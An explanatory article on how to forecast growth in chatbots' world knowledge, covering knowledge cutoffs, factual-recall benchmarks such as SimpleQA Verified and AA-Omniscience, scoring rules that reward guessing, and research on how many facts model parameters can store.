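# Predicting the growth of a chatbot's world knowledge, and the limits of forecasting AI capabilities

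## What it means to predict that a chatbot will know more

A general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a computer program that answers questions and carries out written tasks in ordinary language. It produces its answers with a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. World knowledge is what such a model can state or use about people, places, events, subjects and the way things work, beyond what the user put in the prompt. Since late 2022, each generation of chatbots has tended to have more of it than the one before, and many people expect this to continue. That expectation is reasonable, but nobody can check it as stated, partly because "more" has several meanings and a chatbot can improve in one sense without improving in another.

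### Where the knowledge comes from

A language model learns facts by predicting text, not by having developers enter them. The developers gather a huge body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that actually came next would have received slightly higher probabilities. For example, a model predicts text about Burkina Faso better if it gives "Ouagadougou" a high probability after "The capital of Burkina Faso is". The adjustments therefore gradually store this fact across the parameters, in a form that nobody can simply look up.

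When training ends, the model no longer has the text, only the parameters. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), reports 1.6 trillion parameters for its V4-Pro and 284 billion for the smaller V4-Flash.

A pretrained model continues text, and developers use post-training to turn it into a useful assistant. According to the GPT-4.5 system card (OpenAI, 2025), that model's post-training included supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model based on people's preferences between answers. Developers also use post-training to make reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Post-training can add facts, but much of its effect is on how a model uses the facts it already has, including whether it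 attempts an answer when it has little relevant information.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing, and the release comes months later. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026 for a model that went on sale on 9 June. A new model doesn't always bring a new cutoff. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all have the January date in Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. 一色 (2025), in *GPT-5.2登場 知識は2025年8月まで刷新、最高性能の“代償”とは*, noted that OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.1 had no knowledge past September 2024, and that GPT-5.2 moved the date to August 2025 when it came out on 11 December 2025. Just before that release, the cutoff of OpenAI's main model was more than fourteen months old.

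A chatbot can answer questions about events after its training cutoff by searching the web. The program fetches web pages and adds their text to the prompt, and the model uses that text to answer. In a closed-book answer, the model uses only its parameters. The two kinds of answer can look the same to the user, but they fail for different reasons. A closed-book answer fails when the model did not learn the fact well enough in training to recall it, while a searched answer fails when the search returns the wrong page or the model misreads the right one.

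### Four claims in one

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. In *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), the company claimed that the model had "broader knowledge and a deeper understanding of the world", citing a score of 62.5% on SimpleQA, a test of short but hard factual questions. Developers regularly make such claims. On 24 April 2026, DeepSeek advertised "Rich World Knowledge" for V4-Pro, saying it led all other open models and trailed only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

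OpenAI's phrase already joins two different things, breadth and understanding. Someone who predicts that chatbots' knowledge "will keep growing" could mean any of four:

1. **The closed-book claim.** The best models will answer more questions correctly without search or other tools.
2. **The fixed-size claim.** A model with a given number of parameters will know more than an older model with the same number.
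3. **The up-to-date claim.** A chatbot as people actually use it, search included, will keep up with events.
4. **The understanding claim.** Models will better understand how things work, and not only recall facts about them.

The closed-book claim can come true while the fixed-size claim does not. Suppose models are asked, "Which architect designed the old town hall of Kiruna, in northern Sweden?" Next year's best model, twice the size of this year's, answers correctly where this year's failed, but a new small model fails just as its predecessor of the same size did. Microsoft's *GPT-4.5 Preview*, a catalogue entry for GPT-4.5, describes it as larger than previous GPT models and trained for longer. The model's SimpleQA score is therefore evidence that the best models were improving, but not evidence about what a model of constant size can learn.

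The opposite happens with an easy question such as "What is the currency of Bhutan?" With better training text, a phone-sized model might answer it when last year's could not. The largest models have long been able to answer it. If they have stopped improving on harder questions, the fixed-size claim holds but the closed-book claim fails.

The claim that a chatbot will be up to date can be tested with a question such as "On what day did OpenAI launch GPT-6.2 Astra?" IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives the date as 17 November 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 eight days earlier, with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Fable 5.2 could not have learned the launch date in training, but with a search tool it could find the answer on a single reliable news page. A chatbot with search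 can therefore stay current even if its closed-book knowledge doesn't grow. Without search, even a model with record closed-book scores becomes more outdated every day.

Testing the claim about understanding requires a question whose answer nobody would look up, such as "A coin lies loose under an upturned cup on the table. Someone lifts the cup and carries it to the kitchen. Where is the coin?" A model could gain thousands of facts about coins, cups and kitchens and still get this wrong. According to heise online's February summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that models which excel in complex contexts fail at simple tasks such as counting objects or reasoning about physical space. Later models may well have closed some of that gap.

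There is also evidence that a model can lead in reasoning while trailing in factual recall. In results collected by handyai in *Model Drop*, DeepSeek's V4-Pro set a record of 90.2 on a reasoning test called Apex Shortlist, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 89.1. But it scored 57.9 against Gemini's 75.6 on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, which was its widest gap to any current leading model. GPT-4.5 had the opposite profile when compared with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. It solved 36.7% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, while o3-mini solved 87.3% at its high setting. Yet GPT-4.5 scored higher on MMMLU, a multilingual test of academic subjects, by 85.1% to 81.1%. These figures show that a model can score higher on facts without scoring higher on reasoning, but they don't settle the claim about understanding, because competition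 mathematics is a narrow stand-in for understanding how the world works.

DeepSeek's smaller model, V4-Flash, provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It has under a fifth of V4-Pro's parameters. DeepSeek says that V4-Flash comes close to the larger model in reasoning, but does not say the same about its world knowledge.

### What a usable forecast contains

The prediction that a chatbot's knowledge will keep growing cannot be proved wrong. If next year's models score higher on one test, the prediction looks good, and if they score lower on another, the forecaster can say that growth takes time. A usable forecast avoids this by specifying a measured quantity, a date, a probability, and a rule for judging the outcome.

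People most often leave out the probability, and without it a forecast can't be compared with the outcome. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, that doesn't prove the forecaster wrong. But over a hundred such forecasts, about sixty of the events should happen, and if only thirty do, the forecaster judged the chances badly.

Insiders also make incomplete forecasts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that "further transformative capabilities" should be expected once the company's models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 (log-perplexity is a measure of prediction error; lower is better). He added, "I don't know what those capabilities will be." The forecast has a threshold, but no named capability, no date for reaching the threshold and no probability. Outsiders also could not measure the threshold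 themselves. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), which dates the post to 22 November 2026, points out that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code. Elsewhere in the post, Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027, but "conceivably" could mean a probability of 2% or 50%.

Rewriting the vague claim starts with choosing something to measure. SimpleQA Verified will do for the closed-book claim. According to ForkLog's *DeepSeek unveils a rival to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini*, the scores around V4's release in April 2026 were 75.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57.9 for V4-Pro and 46.2 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. With that as a starting point, the claim becomes:

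> There is a 60% probability that, by 31 December 2027, at least one general-purpose model will have correctly answered at least 90% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified without search or other tools. The forecast comes true if the model's developer or the test's maintainers publish such a score by that date, and otherwise fails. Questions the model declines to answer do not count as correct.

The 60% figure is an illustration, not an estimate. The threshold is demanding because Gemini 3.1 Pro missed or declined to answer about 24 of every 100 questions, and for the forecast to come true, some model would have to bring that down to 10.

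How a forecast treats declined answers can decide whether it comes true. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 factual questions on 41 subjects without letting it look anything up, and marked each answer as right, wrong or declined. Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong ones, so a forecast of "more correct answers" would have come true and one of "fewer false statements" would not. When Anthropic weighed right answers against wrong ones, Sonnet 5.5 scored higher than Sonnet 5 but lower than the other Claude models in the comparison.

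A forecast about SimpleQA Verified applies only to the closed-book claim. For the fixed-size claim, the forecaster would add a size limit, say 284 billion parameters, and count only open-weight models, since outsiders can check their size. For the up-to-date claim, the forecaster would use questions about the past week's events and let the chatbot search. The understanding claim is the hardest to define precisely, because people disagree about which test would count.

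### From computing power to a date

The 60% has to come from somewhere, and a forecaster who wants to defend it with more than a feeling has to follow a chain of causes:

computing power and text → loss → stored knowledge and skills → test scores → dates

Pachocki describes the early part similarly. A developer builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a large body of text, and then draws out the model's latent abilities by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

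Pretraining reduces a model's loss, also called log-perplexity, which is its average penalty per token on text it did not see in training. If the model gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, the penalty for that token is −ln *p*. The penalty is 0 for certainty, 0.69 for a probability of one half and 2.3 for one tenth. Pachocki reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, these values correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and over 45% for the right token. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate loss to computing power, model size and the amount of text, which makes this the best-measured link in the chain.

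The next link, from loss to knowledge and skills, is weaker. Loss is an average over all tokens, so a lower loss does not show which facts or skills a model has gained. Most tokens in ordinary text carry no rare fact, so a model can get better at predicting text overall without learning more about Swedish municipal architecture. OpenAI's figures also measure how well a model predicts the company's code, which is at best indirect evidence of what it knows about history or geography. Pachocki writes that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

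A model's scores depend on what happens after pretraining as well as on what the model has stored. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi observed that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He concluded that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise attributes significant recent gains to techniques that use more computing power on intermediate steps before the final answer. A 2023 forecast based on loss alone would have missed most of this progress. The closed-book claim is probably less vulnerable to this error than the understanding claim, because longer thinking can help a model derive a result but can't do much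 to supply an arbitrary fact it never stored.

The prediction also needs a date. Even with a perfect formula for predicting test scores from computing power, a forecaster would still have to estimate when a developer will have the chips, the money and the finished model, and whether it will choose to release the model. The claim that the chatbot will be up to date depends instead on how often developers refresh their training text and what search tools they attach to the product.

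Uncertainty compounds across the four links. If a forecaster gives each link an 80% chance of holding and treats them as independent, the whole chain has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, chance of holding. A forecaster can instead skip the intermediate links and plot test scores directly against time. That avoids explaining how any link works, but it assumes that all of them will keep behaving as they did during the years plotted.

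## How factual knowledge is tested and how scores have moved

A person or another model scores a closed-book test by comparing the answers with a key. Researchers have had to replace these tests every few years because of saturation, which happens when the best models answer nearly every question correctly and their scores are too close together to show which model is better.

### From multiple choice to short answers

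The best-known early test, Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), dates from 2021 and consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Leading models now score above 90%, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors. A harder successor, MMLU-Pro, has ten options per question. VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had dropped MMLU-Pro from its composite index.

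On MMLU, a model only has to recognize the right answer, but on SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, it has to produce the answer itself. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions with short answers, such as a name or a date, and OpenAI's researchers deliberately made it hard. GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50% in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). A few months later, OpenAI claimed a score of 62.5% for GPT-4.5.

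Google researchers later found many problems with SimpleQA. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) counted 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Training text that included a good list of Colombian towns could alone have raised a model's score by 2.7 points. Haas and colleagues removed near-duplicates and questions that shared a source, balanced the topics and answer types, and checked the answer key against other sources. They also removed questions whose sources were on websites that restrict the use of their content for AI training. These changes left 1,000 of the 4,326 questions.

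Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on the new version, 55.6. This is an F1 score, which combines the share of all questions the model got right with the share of attempted questions it got right. If *c* is the share of all questions answered correctly and *t* the share attempted, F1 = 2*c* / (1 + *t*). A model could score 55.6 by attempting every question and getting 55.6% right, or by attempting 80% and getting 50% of all questions right. A later figure, such as the 75.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in April 2026, is directly comparable only if it is also an F1 score and not the plain share of right answers.

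FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of Google's FACTS leaderboard, uses questions on topics that many users have shown interest in. The designers kept only questions that were still hard for models. They also required Wikipedia to support every answer, so that the fact had probably appeared in a model's training data (*The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025). A wrong answer therefore suggests that the model failed to store or recall the fact, not that the fact was missing from its training data. To keep the answers from going out of date, the designers used facts that don't change or put a date in the question, such as "Who was US president in 1995?"

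### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues partly blamed this grading for hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues designed a test based on this argument.

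The argument starts with a model that doesn't know an answer but has some chance *p* of guessing it. Guessing earns *p* points on average and declining earns none, so guessing never lowers the model's expected score. Developers want high scores, so they tend to favor versions of a model that always attempt an answer, and post-training reinforces the habit. The scoring is therefore part of the reason models keep making confident false statements.

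Deducting points for wrong answers discourages guessing. If a wrong answer loses *w* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *w*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *w* / (1 + *w*). With no penalty, any guess that might be right raises the expected score. With a penalty of half a point, *p* must be above one third, and with a penalty of a full point, above one half. The F1 score also discourages guessing, but more weakly. A guess raises it on average when *p* is greater than half the model's current F1. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had an F1 of 55.6, that threshold was about 28%.

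A penalty only helps if a model's confidence bears some relation to its accuracy, and the evidence on this is mixed. Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, asked models to state their confidence in each answer. GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right, with a calibration error of 89%, so its stated confidence was typically about 89 percentage points away from its accuracy. For GPT-5 the error was 50%. But the AA-Omniscience results show that some models decline far more often than others when they lack the answer, so developers can at least partly change the tendency to guess.

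### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis published AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, tested them on models from many developers, and removed questions that were too easy or ambiguous. One question is which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, so a rising score does not necessarily mean that models know more about other countries, such as Burkina Faso.

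Each model is instructed to admit when it doesn't know, since that is better than a wrong answer. A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect, or an abstention if it gives no answer. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, the answer key lists 24.8, so "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect.

If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstained responses, and *N* is their total, the three main measures are:

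- accuracy = *c* / *N*
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / *N*

The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions that the model did not get right, not among all its answers. It therefore measures how often the model gives a false answer when it lacks the correct one. The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100 and deducts a full point for each wrong answer.

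GPT-5 at its "high" reasoning setting shows how the three are related. It got 39% of the questions right. Its hallucination rate was 81%, so it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions. Its net score was therefore roughly 39 − 49 = −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got fewer questions right, 36%, but its net score was 4.8 because it got only about 31% wrong. Over the 6,000 questions, GPT-5 gave slightly more correct answers than Claude 4.1 Opus but about 1,100 more false ones.

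The table adds two other models from the same round of tests. The accuracies and hallucination rates come from Jackson and colleagues, except for Claude 4.1 Opus's hallucination rate of 48%, which comes from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The other columns are calculated from the formulas, except for Claude 4.1 Opus's net score, which is the published figure.

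| Model, November 2025 | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 12% | about −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 22% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 62% | about −6 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, had a better net score than GPT-5 with fewer than half as many right answers. The net score therefore measures caution as well as knowledge, and a model could raise it a long way without learning any new facts. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of the 36 they tested. They suggest that a future version of the test could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25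 instead of 0. No single penalty is right for every use, because a false answer does more harm in a hospital than in a pub quiz.

Accuracy is closer to what the closed-book claim is about, but it also depends on how willing a model is to guess. Claude 4.1 Opus declined, or only partly answered, about a third of the questions. If it had guessed at all of these and been right one time in ten, its accuracy would have risen by about three points, to 39%, enough to match GPT-5. A forecaster needs accuracy to see how many facts a model can produce, and the share of wrong answers to see how much it guessed.

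### The scores since November 2025

The best accuracy has risen quickly. On 24 April 2026, GPT-5.5 led the test's public leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, with 57%. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first on 18 August, with 65%, and reported 67% for its successor, Fable 5.1, on 16 September. In October the company replaced the test with version 1.1. Fable 5.1 was also first on the new leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 68% in a copy from 1 November. These are the newest figures found, and they predate the November releases of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

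| Date | Version | Best accuracy | Best net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1 | 39% (Grok 4, GPT-5) | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) |
| 24 April 2026 | 1 | 57% (GPT-5.5) | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| 18 August 2026 | 1 | 65% (Claude Fable 5) | 43 (Claude Fable 5) |
| 16 September 2026 | 1 | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| 1 November 2026 | 1.1 | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

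The 39% and the 68% are not directly comparable because they come from different versions of the test. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed saturated questions and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and fixed those that were ambiguous or contained errors. Removing saturated questions makes a test harder. For example, if GPT-5's 39% had included 600 questions that every leading model gets right, removing them would have left it with 1,740 right answers out of 5,400, or 32%. Comparing the old 39% with the new 68% therefore tends to understate the progress, and most models do have lower net scores on version 1.1 than on version 1.

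The leading model, Fable 5.1, scored about the same on both versions, though, with 67% on the old one and 68% on the new one, perhaps because repairing questions raised its score about as much as selecting harder ones lowered it. The one-point gap could also be chance, since the particular questions included in a 3,000-question test can easily shift a score by a point or two.

The safest comparison uses version 1 alone, on which the top accuracy rose from 39% (GPT-5) to 67% (Fable 5.1) in ten months. More guessing can't explain that rise, because the two models gave a definite answer, right or wrong, about equally often (88% and 91% of the time). Fable 5.1 had a net score of 43, so it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, compared with GPT-5's 49%. On the facts that this test covers, the best models could recall much more in September 2026 than in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues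 also found that larger open-weight models tended to have higher accuracy, which raises the question of how many facts a model of a given size can store.

The model with the most right answers still doesn't have the best net score. On version 1.1, Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it gets about 22% of the questions wrong and its hallucination rate is 22/32, or roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The net score divided by 100 equals *A* − *h*(1 − *A*), where *A* is the accuracy and *h* the hallucination rate, both as fractions, so Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is (0.54 + 0.11) / 1.11, or about 59%. It therefore gives about nine fewer right answers per hundred questions than Fable 5.1, but also about seventeen fewer wrong ones.

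A hallucination rate alone reveals very little about how much a model knows. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on version 1 in both August and September 2026, at 1%. A model that small can only reach such a rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer.

### Other reasons a score can rise

Test designers often keep a question only if current models fail it, which makes the first scores artificially low. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. The designers ask each question once and keep the roughly 50 that the model failed. When they ask those again, the model gets about 25 right without having learned anything. A later model with the same knowledge would also beat the first scores, because the designers didn't use its failures to choose the questions.

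Some of the rise on AA-Omniscience between November 2025 and April 2026 is probably a rebound of this kind, though nobody has measured how much. The ten-point rise between April and September is less likely to be a rebound, because neither GPT-5.5 nor Fable 5.1 existed when Artificial Analysis chose the original questions.

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training text of later models, which can then repeat the answers. Artificial Analysis published only 600 of the original 6,000 questions, which limits how much leaks could raise a score. Even if Fable 5.1 had memorized all 600 answers, it would still have needed to get about 63% of the other 5,400 right to reach 67% overall. Leaks from the published set could therefore account for at most four points of the 28-point rise.

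On version 1.1, models score nearly the same on the public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points across 86 models. This mainly shows that the two sets are equally hard. It is weak evidence against leaks, because the comparison was made when version 1.1 launched and the models had had little or no chance to train on the newly published questions. The comparison will become more informative as new models arrive. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its composite index in September, it gave more weight to private test sets in general, to prevent developers from gaming the results.

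A model's score can also rise without any change to the model, when someone corrects the test. Haas and colleagues measured Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score at each stage of their revision of SimpleQA. The score rose from 54.0 to 56.5 when they removed or corrected questions with conflicting sources, and to 58.4 when they accepted a range of values for numerical answers. It then fell to 55.6 when they dropped 73 questions that all the leading models could answer.

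Grading can be hard. For a question about how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913, the answer key has 200. A model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. Whether that counts as right depends on the grader's instructions. Errors in the key also limit scores. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that knows every fact will score about 95%, and to score higher it would have to give the same wrong answers. A forecast that some model will reach 90% on SimpleQA Verified therefore depends partly on how accurate the key is.

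The model that grades AA-Omniscience answers also changed on 6 August 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the graders for that test and two others. Scores rose slightly, with most models moving by less than a point on the composite index. The company didn't give a separate figure for AA-Omniscience, so a small part of the gain between April and August may come from the new grader.

### When a test mixes knowledge with reasoning

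Part of Humanity's Last Exam tests what models know, though the whole exam is often treated as such a test. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, wrote its 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects. Before submitting a question, they had to try it on several leading models, and it went forward only if the models failed. Human experts then reviewed the questions that passed this check, about 13,000 out of more than 70,000 attempts.

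Some questions depend on an obscure fact. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. A model that never learned this fact can't work it out by reasoning. Another describes a random process on the edges of a graph and asks for which classes of graph it settles into a uniform distribution. That question supplies the definitions, and answering it mostly takes deduction. Mathematics makes up 41% of the test, and the humanities and social sciences 9%.

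GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right, the reasoning model o1 got 8.0%, and GPT-5, which came out after the test was public, got 25.3%. The lowest scores mean very little, because about a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so random guessing alone could score close to 5%. The increase to 25.3% is real, but the total doesn't show how much came from new facts and how much from better reasoning.

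Some evidence suggests that reasoning matters a great deal. When the test's developers sorted the answers of several reasoning models by length, accuracy rose steadily with each doubling of the number of tokens, up to about 16,000, and then fell. Longer thinking may also help a model recall facts it has stored, so better reasoning may not explain the whole gain. The comparison is also rough, because longer answers may come from different kinds of questions than shorter ones.

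A newer version, HLE-Diamond, tests reasoning and knowledge separately. Its developers divided its 1,000 questions into 500 on reasoning and 500 on knowledge, and Artificial Analysis reports a score for each half as well as the total. Suppose a model scores 40% on both halves and its successor scores 60% overall. The successor may have improved to 60% on each half, or it may have reached 80% on reasoning and stayed at 40% on knowledge. In the second case, a forecaster who had predicted growth in world knowledge from the total score would have been wrong.

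## How many facts a model can store

Longer thinking can't supply a fact that a model never stored, so the closed-book claim depends on how many facts fit into a model's parameters and which facts end up there. Researchers have studied the first question with made-up facts in small models, and the second with real facts in models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters.

### How training stores a fact

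Today's chatbots mostly use a design called the transformer, which passes text through a stack of layers. Some of these, the feed-forward layers, work rather like a lookup table, according to earlier research summarized in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026). The words "The capital of Burkina Faso is" produce a pattern of numbers inside the model. Certain units in a feed-forward layer respond to that pattern and raise the probability of "Ouagadougou". Researchers have traced individual facts to particular parameters and edited the facts by changing those parameters.

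The comparison with a table goes only so far, because the same parameters serve many facts at once. The location is also flexible. When Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, removed the feed-forward layers from their models altogether, the models still stored nearly as much after long training. (This Li is Yuanzhi Li, not Bojie Li.)

A model rarely stores a fact that appears only once in its training data. Each training step changes the parameters only slightly, and later steps on other text can push the same parameters in other directions, undoing the change. If the fact appears many times, the small changes add up.

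Researchers count an exposure each time a model encounters a fact in training, however the fact is worded. A single pass through the training text can include many exposures to the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li think it plausible that one pass through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, exposes a model to the capital of the United States a million times. A rarer fact, such as the architect of a Swedish town hall, might appear only twice.

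### Two bits per parameter

It is hard to count the facts a real chatbot has stored, because nobody outside the company knows exactly what text it learned from, and a right answer may be a lucky inference. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided these problems by inventing the facts. They generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on 2 October 1996, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta. A program put each person's details into English sentences, varying the wording and order, and the researchers trained small language models from scratch on these sentences alone.

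Allen-Zhu and Li measured the stored knowledge in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a museum could have opened in any of 512 equally likely years, picking out the right one takes nine bits, because 2⁹ = 512. A model that has narrowed the choice to two equally likely years has stored eight of the nine bits. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the fewest bits that could reproduce the biographies as accurately as the trained model did, then divided that number by the model's number of parameters. For example, a model with 100 million parameters that holds 220 million bits stores 2.2 bits per parameter.

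After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. This figure hardly changed with the depth or width of the model, the number of people or the length of the names. After only 100 exposures, it fell to about 1 bit. The design of the model also began to matter, with the older GPT-2 design storing about 1.3 times as much as the Llama and Mistral designs.

Developers often shrink a finished model by storing each parameter less precisely, which matters for models that have to fit on a phone. In these experiments, reducing the parameters to 8 bits each caused no loss of knowledge, but at 4 bits each, the capacity dropped to 0.7 bits per parameter.

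At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than that, so a well-trained model of this size could hold all of it. Wikipedia had 4.5 billion English words in early 2024, and they estimate that the textbooks have under 16 billion, excluding overlaps. That allows about 0.7 bits per word, which may be enough because most words in a sentence state no new fact. But their estimate of how much knowledge the text contains is a guess, and the models in the experiments all had fewer than a billion parameters.

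The larger problem is that real training text contains much more than clean biographies, so Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven tokens of junk text for every useful one. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model's capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20. More exposures recovered most of the lost capacity. Putting the same special marker in front of every useful passage was a much simpler remedy, and it reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The model learned on its own to favor marked text, much as it might learn to favor paragraphs that begin with "wikipedia.org".

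The table applies these ratios to the 7-billion-parameter example.

| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Knowledge in a 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures, no junk | 2 | 14 billion bits |
| 100 exposures, no junk | 1 | 7 billion bits |
| 1,000 exposures, seven parts junk | about 0.8 | 5.4 billion bits |
| 100 exposures, seven parts junk, useful text marked | about 0.5 | 3.5 billion bits |
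| 100 exposures, seven parts junk | about 0.05 | 0.35 billion bits |

The best and worst rows differ by a factor of 40, even though the model is the same size in both. A forecaster who knows only the number of parameters can therefore set an upper limit on a model's knowledge but can't predict how close the model will come to it.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, from hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. Their method separates what a model retains about a specific dataset from what it has learned about the general process that produced the data. They then eliminated the general part, so that everything left was memorization. The 3.6 bits are therefore closer to a model's total storage capacity, while Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits count facts that a model can give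 back when asked. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter model would hold about 25 billion bits, but some of those might store the exact wording of a sentence, which wouldn't help the model answer a question about the sentence's content.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on increasingly large datasets. The models memorized until they reached capacity, then retained less about individual items and relied more on general patterns. Developers train chatbots on far more text than a model could memorize, so the models can't retain most particular details.

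### Which facts get in

A model mostly loses rare details. A few facts appear in an enormous number of documents, but most of the world's facts appear in only a handful each. These rarer facts are called the long tail.

Kandpal and colleagues made the classic measurement in *Large language models struggle to learn long-tail knowledge* (2023). According to *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026), Kandpal's team found that a model's accuracy on a question was strongly correlated with the number of training documents that mention the question's subject. Accuracy on rare facts also rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Within the BLOOM family of models, size accounted for 98% of the variation.

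Later evidence suggests that whether a model learns a fact depends on how often that fact appears in the training text, not on how famous its subject is. Bojie Li asked models for the names of things and the years they were founded. For obscure subjects, the models got 30% of the names and 26% of the years right. For prominent ones, they got 73% of the names but only 47% of the years. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents that don't include its opening year. Models did better than expected on the founding years of academic journals and worse than expected on those of towns. A town's founding year often appears in only one sentence of a history section, and the rest of the text about the town covers subjects such as weather, sport and trains.

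The model's recognition of computer scientists was just as uneven. It recognized those with common East Asian names about half as often as those with unique names and similar citation counts, probably because facts about people who share a name are harder to attach to the right person. It recognized a researcher who built a widely used tool far more often than one with many more citations but no such tool.

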